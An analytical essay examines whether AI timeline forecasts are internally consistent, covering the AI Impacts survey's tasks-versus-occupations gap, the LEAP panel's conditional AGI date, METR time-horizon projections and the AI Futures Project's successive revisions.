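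Because occupations consist of tasks, the date O for occupations can't be later than the date H for tasks, so O − H ≤ 0. The wording also makes the occupations milestone slightly easier to reach, because somebody only has to be *able* to build the machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* nearly accepts this constraint, saying that reaching the tasks milestone either implies having reached the occupations milestone or suggests being close to it. A gap of a few years might count as close, but a gap of 56 years hardly would.

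### Is the gap an artefact of the method?

The published dates involve a lot of processing, so it's worth looking at what the researchers actually answered. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts gives the raw medians for 2023. The first three rows come from the respondents who estimated years, and the last three from those who estimated probabilities:

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task | All occupations |
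|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The order is wrong in every row. The date given a 50% chance is 50 years later for occupations than for tasks, and respondents who estimated probabilities gave occupations a much lower chance than tasks, even with ten extra years. The contradiction therefore doesn't come from the curves or from mixing the two versions of the question.

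The version of the question does affect the dates, though. For the same tasks milestone, people who estimated years put the 50% date 20 years away, while the probabilities other people estimated reached 50% only at 40 years. Comparing a date from one version with a date from the other can easily produce an apparent 20-year contradiction that has nothing to do with AI. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

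### Who contradicted themselves?

AI Impacts asked two groups of researchers one question each, so no researcher gave both dates. But because it assigned the questions at random, the two groups should hold similar views, and a difference of opinion between them could hardly explain a gap this large.

Random assignment also lets us estimate how many researchers would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions separately. Among those who estimated years in 2023, at least 85% of the tasks group put the 50% date no more than 50 years away. At least half of the occupations group put it 70 or more years away. If everyone had answered both questions in the same way as these groups, the two shares would overlap by at least

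85% + 50% − 100% = 35%.

So at least about a third of researchers would have put occupations later than tasks, and the true share could be much higher. This estimate ignores sampling error and assumes that answering one question doesn't affect the answer to the other. Someone who saw both questions on the same page might well notice the inconsistency and change an answer.

### Possible explanations

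The tasks question, unlike the occupations question, also asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The tasks date is therefore conditional on that assumption, so a researcher who expects a war or a ban on research could coherently give a later date for occupations than for tasks.

We can calculate how likely such a disruption would have to be. Adamczewski also gives the 20%, 50% and 80% dates from the original method:

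| Chance | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

(His 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.) Treat these averages as the view of one forecaster, who gives a probability p that a disruption breaks the assumption. The overall chance of the tasks milestone by 2047 is then at least (1 − p) × 50%. The chance of full automation by 2047 has to be at least as high, but it is at most 20%, because it only reaches 20% in 2051. So

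(1 − p) × 50% ≤ 20%,

which makes p at least 60%. The instruction can explain the whole gap only if researchers think that a major disruption to science is more likely than not. It may explain part of it.

The order of the questions may matter too. AI Impacts asked about several specific occupations before asking about all occupations. In 2023 these included truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. A respondent who has just thought about surgery may find it harder to imagine machines doing every job. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and doesn't bring any particular difficulty to mind. This explanation seems plausible to me, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of the gap it explains.

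Alternatively, respondents may have taken "all occupations" to mean a more demanding milestone than the definition describes. The 2023 survey also asked 282 researchers what would happen after machines could do every task. Their median estimate was a 60% chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years. If that chance doesn't depend on when the tasks milestone happens, such machines have at least a 30% chance of existing by 2077, because 50% × 60% = 30%. A straight line between the 20% and 50% dates in the occupations forecast gives a chance of about a third by then. The occupations date would therefore be fairly reasonable if the question had asked about machines vastly better than people.

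According to Portfolio, the newest survey suggests that different definitions and wordings may explain part of the gap. I would call the gap a contradiction caused by wording, because the difference in definitions should move the dates in the opposite direction.

### Which date should you use?

Adamczewski's merged forecast gives the two questions equal weight and reaches 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that without a merged forecast, readers choose whichever date suits them, mostly the earlier one. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two results, and six of those mentioned only the result for tasks.

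Merging is a sensible way to get a single headline date, but as a repair it has the drawback described in the previous section. Someone who sees only "2073" can't tell that one group of answers pointed to 2047 and another to 2116. Even before merging, the average for occupations hides a split among respondents. For 2080 and 2100, many gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near 100%. Few of them can have thought that full automation was about as likely as not by either date.

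For a network of dates, I would enter the two results as separate milestones, keep the constraint between them, and report that the dates violate it. If you need one date, I would also state which question it answers.

### The expert panel's conditional date for AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI. The panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%, although a heading in the institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast, which on its own suggests a 50% chance.

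The question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this, assuming that it happens. The median expert gave 80% for the first part and 2050 for the second. As with the conditional dates discussed earlier, multiplying the two probabilities gives the overall one:

| Date | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
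|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional 50% date, 2050, and the conditional 75% date, 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median. The correction grows for later quantiles. The overall 75% date is the conditional 93.75% date, which the summary doesn't give, and the overall 90% date lies beyond 2100 or never comes.

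This calculation uses the panel's medians as if they came from one person, which is only an approximation. Here are three invented panelists for whom it fails:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Clara | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 50%. Multiplying medians is exact if ranking the panelists by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That is probably roughly true of real panels, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

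### Agreement that AGI exists

The panel's date is also for a different event than most AGI dates. A majority of experts might not agree that AGI exists until several years after a system first meets the criteria, or they might agree too early, about a system that doesn't meet them. So a network needs separate points for "AGI exists" and "the panel agrees that AGI exists", and neither has to come first. If you expect agreement to take up to three years and never to come early, an agreement date of 2057 corresponds to AGI between 2054 and 2057.

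The comments on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* include a dispute over this kind of question. An earlier survey asked panelists what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" progress scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report presented this as the probability of that scenario. Critics, including the commentator titotal, objected that panelists had predicted other people's answers. The institute then changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the scenario.

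I think the critics were right, because the same answer can come from different beliefs. An expert who is certain that rapid progress won't happen, but expects 23% of colleagues to say that it did, would answer 23%. So would an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening and that everyone would recognise it if it did.

The AGI question is less vulnerable to this because it is about whether more than half of the panel agrees, which either happens or doesn't. The 80% is therefore a probability, but it is the probability of that agreement rather than of AGI existing.

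The summary also gives two different definitions of AGI. The main text requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The footnote sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require success in every occupation, so either definition could be met first. The main text's definition is fuller and is the one to use.

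### Comparing the panel with the survey

The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skills and allows a cost of up to five times that of a person, so it should be easier to meet in most respects. Yet the panel gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

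The wait for a commercial product and for experts to agree could account for some of the difference, since the tasks question ignores adoption. But the two groups probably disagree too. To accept both forecasts, you would have to believe that experts will agree on AGI only many years after machines can do everything. The panel's forecast doesn't conflict with the survey's occupations date of 2098, because the easier target comes first. The panel can therefore look slow or fast compared with the survey, depending on which of the survey's two dates you quote.

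On average, the panel's experts gave a 24% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would make it a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture. They gave another 11% to something greater still, for a total of 35%. The same straight-line method gives about a 22% chance that the panel agrees by 2040 that AGI has arrived. These forecasts conflict if only AGI could have such an effect and experts would recognise it at once. The panel made neither claim, so I wouldn't call this a contradiction. The 35% is also an average, while the 22% comes from medians, and a minority with very high probabilities raises an average much more than a median.

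### Eight-hour software tasks by 2030

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance that it reaches eight hours by 2030. METR's result of 8 May 2026 was already 3.1 hours.

Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes log₂(8/3.1), or about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the rate in recent estimates, it reaches 8 hours after about five and a half months, in late October 2026. If it doesn't reach 8 hours until the middle of 2030, each doubling takes about three years.

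That comparison is slightly unfair to the panelists because many of them may have answered before the new result. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. From there, the same date requires 2.4 doublings at about 21 months each, which is still slow but less extreme. A new result can make an unchanged date much harder to defend within three weeks, so the check should include what the forecaster could have known at the time.

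The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 provides a fairer test, because it comes from the same survey. The table shows the doubling times implied by each group's medians, with a bare year meaning the middle of that year:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | 8 hours reached in | Doubling time until the end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 2.8 years |
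| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7.4 years |

All three groups expected the horizon to keep growing quickly for eight months and then slow sharply. The record can only rise, so these forecasts are points on a single rising curve and can't contradict each other. But the experts' forecasts require the doubling time to become nearly five times longer after December 2026.

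In the forecasts described earlier, which are based on OpenAI's spending plans, the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. That would probably be too late to delay the eight-hour milestone until 2030. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. An expert defending 2030 would need a reason for progress to slow almost immediately, or a problem with the measurement, such as a shortage of suitable long tasks.

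I suspect many panelists estimated the two numbers separately and never worked out the growth rate between them. The next survey could show panelists the implied doubling time and ask whether they want to change either answer. As published, the forecasts are consistent with each other, and they imply that the recent trend will not continue.

### OpenAI's target and its president's hint

Statements by company leaders are harder to test because they are often targets or remarks made for different audiences. It only makes sense to test them against other statements by the same person or company.

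OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it was still giving in September 2026. A company can set a target that it has only a 30% chance of reaching, so this target doesn't imply a miss rate. It also sets only an upper bound on R, the date of the automated researcher. With R measured in years from 1 January 2027, that bound is R ≤ 1.25 if the whole of March counts.

In the same month, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman hinted that the company's new model Astra may mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a summary of a Bloomberg article by the Greek news site Insider.gr. If AGI can do nearly all human work, it can do AI research, so the automated researcher must arrive no later than AGI. If Astra does mark the beginning of the AGI era, OpenAI would already have reached its 2028 target.

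Even this isn't a contradiction, because "by March 2028" includes 2026. You get one only if you add that OpenAI had not yet reached its target at the end of September 2026, which the continued use of the target suggests. With G as the date of AGI and early September 2026 as −0.33, the cycle is

Z → G → R → Z: −0.33 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.08.

The length of about a month means little, since it grows for as long as the target stays open. The weakness of the links matters more. Brockman hinted at a possibility and didn't announce a date. An "AGI era" might begin with a system that still can't do a researcher's job, and he may use the term more loosely than someone who sets research targets. I would attribute this to different definitions, unless OpenAI says Astra meets a definition of AGI that includes research.

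Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told his staff that he was open to slowing the company's development, according to the same article. This doesn't contradict the target either, because he didn't say when a slowdown would start or how long it would last. But it shows that the target depends on OpenAI not slowing down. If a slowdown doubled the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028, the researcher would arrive in September 2029. OpenAI would then have to change its date, and a reader who kept the old date in the network would find a contradiction that OpenAI had already resolved.

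OpenAI's 2028 date for an automated researcher and the expert panel's 2057 date for AGI come from different sources, and they don't conflict. AGI, as the panel defines it, must master many occupations, including AI research, so an automated researcher should come first. Neither forecast limits the time between the two.

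## Whether consistent timelines are more accurate

Consistent dates can still be wrong, but consistent forecasters could be more accurate on average. There is some evidence of this for questions that resolve within a few months. Few long-range AI forecasts have resolved yet, so the best evidence for those is how forecasters revise their dates. The AI Futures Project is the most useful case because it takes its dates from one simulation and explains its revisions.

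### Why contradictions might reveal a poor forecaster

For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a smaller total squared error, whichever events happen. An incoherent forecaster therefore always loses some accuracy, though the loss may be tiny. Contradictions may also be a sign of carelessness. Someone who rates a system as more likely to be widely used than to exist has probably never compared the two forecasts, and may not have thought hard about either.

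If consistent forecasters are also more accurate, you could use contradictions to decide whom to trust before you know any outcomes. Wang and colleagues tried this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), with nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. They gave less weight to less coherent people, adjusted the forecasts to be coherent, and got a more accurate result than a plain average. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people for extra probabilities about related events, then adjusted and weighted their answers in a similar way, which improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

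Both methods give some people's forecasts more weight and also adjust the forecasts themselves, so not all of the gain comes from finding better forecasters. Neither study could test forecasts of events decades away, because the researchers needed known outcomes to measure accuracy.

### Testing language models for contradictions

Language models are easier to study than people, since you can ask them thousands of related questions separately. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks, including these:

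- Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.
- Consequence: if one event implies another, the second is at least as likely.
- Conditional: the probability of P, times the probability of Q if P happens, equals the probability of both.
- Chained conditional: the same for three events.

The other six cover paraphrases, combinations with "and" and "or", and whether a forecast equals the weighted average of the forecasts with and without some other event.

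Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it without risk. They imagine a market whose opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't (a negative amount is a loss).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The trader's best move is to change these to 44.95% and 55.05%. The profit is then

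- −0.1065 + 0.1167 = 0.0102 if the event happens
- 0.0962 − 0.0861 = 0.0101 if it doesn't.

The trader makes about one cent either way, and a contradiction worth at least that much to the trader counts as a failed check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the trader would make 5.7 cents from them, because an error of the same size is more profitable for the trader near 0% or 100%.

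The forecaster in the invented example gave 90% to wide deployment by a certain date but only 84% to the system existing in time. That contradiction is worth 0.8 cents, so the forecaster would narrowly pass. The threshold is deliberately loose because a language model may give slightly different answers each time you ask it the same question.

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy on two sets of questions, one from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and one generated from news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. A positive correlation means that models with larger contradictions were also less accurate:

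| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The consequence check is the closest to the tests for dates, such as the test that if A has to happen before B, A must be at least as likely as B by every date. Its correlation with accuracy is moderate at best. The conditional checks correlate much more strongly with accuracy, perhaps because a forecaster can't pass them without understanding how events are related. You can ask people the same kind of question. If someone gives 80% to a training run by the end of 2028, 70% to the system by the end of 2029 if the run happens, and 50% to wide deployment by the end of 2031 if both happen, they should give 28% to all three happening by those dates.

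Better language models may simply be better at everything, including consistency. Their error rates on MMLU, a set of exam questions, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of forecasting questions. The combined consistency score is only slightly more informative about those Brier scores.

The study is also old by the standards of AI. It tested models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, which failed more than half of its negation checks. All the questions with known answers resolved between May and August 2024. Paleka and colleagues also built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve no later than 2028. Researchers can already use these to find models that contradict themselves, but they can't test whether consistency predicts accuracy that far ahead until the questions resolve.

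### Making forecasts consistent

If contradictory forecasts tend to be less accurate, removing the contradictions might be an easy way to improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that generates related questions, collects GPT-4o mini's answers, and replaces them with the prices the trader would choose. They repeated the process up to four times.

The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

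The theorem that a coherent adjustment can reduce the total error whatever happens applies to all the related forecasts together, so the error on one of them can still rise. Suppose a model gives 90% to an event that does happen and 50% to its opposite. The nearest coherent probabilities are 70% and 30%. The total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18, but the error on the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.09. If you care only about that question, adjusting for the bad second answer has made your forecast worse.

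A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. For dates, a forecaster could give every milestone the same probability distribution and never put two of them in the wrong order.

### One wrong assumption behind many dates

A model that computes all its dates from the same growth rate will keep them consistent even if the rate is wrong. Suppose one milestone needs a millionfold increase in effective compute and another needs a trillionfold increase. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the milestones arrive after about 10 and 20 years. If it grows tenfold a year, they arrive after 6 and 12. Both forecasts pass every check on the order of the milestones, but they disagree about the second date by eight years.

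Cotra's biological anchors model, described earlier, works in roughly this way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its assumptions held up impressively well, but its date for AGI now looks about twenty years too late. AGI doesn't exist yet, so the twenty-year gap is measured against newer forecasts. Even so, the case suggests that a model with a sound structure can still give the wrong date if its inputs are wrong.

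### How the AI Futures model produces its dates

The AI Futures Project simulates complete histories of AI progress, each in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's whole coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon and uses a guess about the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo's guess since April 2026 has been a task that takes a person one year, at 80% success. The model converts this horizon into effective compute, then calculates when a company will reach that amount. Growth can slow if chips, money or researchers run short, and it can speed up as AI does more of the research.

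In the second stage, AI gets better at choosing research directions and experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes all human AI researchers obsolete. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste already is, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding helps when computing power for experiments is limited.

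The third stage ends with artificial superintelligence (ASI). The model also gives a date for an earlier milestone, "TED-AI", which is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. How fast this stage goes depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations it takes months, while in others progress fades until there is more computing power.

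Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain parameter and calculates one history, so all the dates in that history assume the same growth in compute and the same effects of automation. This avoids the problem with separate ranges described earlier, where a network could combine fast compute growth for one milestone with slow growth for another. A probability distribution made from these histories is also coherent, although you still can't get the median gap between two milestones by subtracting their median dates.

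### Where contradictions can return

The forecasters adjust the simulation's results before publishing them. In December 2025, Lifland forecast a later date for the Automated Coder than his model produced, partly because data might run short. He separately raised the chance of ASI within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. Each change may be sensible, but adjusting the Automated Coder's date and the gap between it and ASI separately doesn't ensure that the two are consistent with a forecast date for ASI.

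Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, found a better way to adjust the model's results. He thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. According to the AI Futures Project, he then reweighted the simulated histories to match his Automated Coder forecast, so that the dates of later milestones changed too.

Suppose 70 of 100 histories contain an Automated Coder by 2030, and 65 of those (an invented figure) also contain TED-AI by then. If Halstead lowered only the Automated Coder's probability to 60%, TED-AI, at 65%, would be more likely than the Automated Coder, even though the Automated Coder has to exist by the time TED-AI does. If he instead gives each of the 70 histories 60/70 of its former weight, the probability of TED-AI also falls, to about 56%.

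Another difficulty is that a detailed story can be the most plausible one available and still be unlikely. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. *AI 2027* describes this as faster than its writers' medians but close to the date most of them thought most likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of maybe 10% or 20% to the goals that the AI develops in the story.

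Writing a story by choosing the most likely outcome at each step can also make it too fast. Suppose a story has three independent steps, one after another, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two, and a 30% chance of taking three. The most likely length of each step is one year, so the story ends after three years. But the most likely total is five years, the median is six, and the chance of finishing in three is 6.4%.

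The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, one of the press reports mentioned earlier, gave a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, seven years after the story's date.

Medians that the group publishes at different times can also seem inconsistent. The December post gives Lifland's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2032, but the April post gives that same forecast as early 2032. Since August 2026, all the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters had already been assuming this, although the supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. If medians from before and after that date differ, part of the reason may be that the question changed.

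### titotal's criticism of the 2025 model

The commentator titotal found a contradiction in the original model behind *AI 2027*. One version of the model started from forecasts of when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but titotal showed that these dates didn't fit the time horizons the forecasters were also using.

The group liked the analysis and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't be in the model at all. It also agreed that a graph it had posted online didn't show the model's typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027, and that one of its arguments for "superexponential" growth didn't work. It paid titotal $500 for finding these mistakes.

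Superexponential growth means that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so a first doubling of four and a half months implies an infinite horizon in under four years. Small changes to this assumption can therefore move the dates a lot. The group kept the assumption, reasoning that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Lifland and titotal also still disagreed about method.

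A consistency check found a mistake in the model, and after corrections Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. But the group now expects AI to advance much faster than he did then. If its latest forecast is right, 2033 was less accurate than 2031.

### How the dates moved

The group has used several milestones, so the table compares medians only within each one. AGI here means TED-AI.

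| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| SAR | Before the November update | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates in December 2025 came mostly from a better model of how AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding. The AI Futures Project estimates that this change moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, more than all the new data did. Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with his intuition that the Automated Coder was at most five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's dates.

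Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. METR had published a revised time horizon with a faster trend, and new models had continued that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The median dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

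The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

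All the forecasters now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts can be coherent, but only if whoever gave TED-AI 65% gives SAR at least 65% by the same date.

The simulation made each of these sets of dates consistent, but the sets can't all have been accurate, because the dates moved several years later and then several years earlier. The errors were in the assumptions that the simulated histories shared, so comparing the dates within one update would not have revealed them.

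### Agreement between several methods

Calculating a date in several ways might reveal a shared error. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did this for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and expected an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

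The AI Futures Project took the similar dates from all three methods as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But the methods differ only in how they determine the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They share the rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows, and the same people chose the parameters. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would have been. By November, the group thought its dates had been too late.

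The November update again uses several methods, and most of the simple ones put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also filter the simulated histories, keeping only those in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in these is February 2027. Each remaining history is still consistent, but such histories were very unlikely under the model, and the group hasn't yet worked out why the model was wrong. A structural error in the model would also affect the remaining histories.

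Comparing forecasts with events can reveal errors that agreement between methods misses. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Whether progress looks slower or faster than the scenario depends on the measure. AI's contribution to the pace of research was one of the measures furthest behind in August, but in November the group put it five months ahead.

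Critics disagree with the latest dates to different degrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considers shorter timelines reasonable but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real research. He also argues that, at 80% success, the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, forecasts that rely on time horizons share an error that makes their dates too early.

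METR's report from inside Anthropic suggests faster progress, while Naam's data from OpenAI suggests slower progress. The two companies may differ, or one measure may be misleading. Measuring the same kind of work in the same way at both companies would help show which. By the start of 2028, we will also know whether the group's forecast of SAR in 2027 was right.
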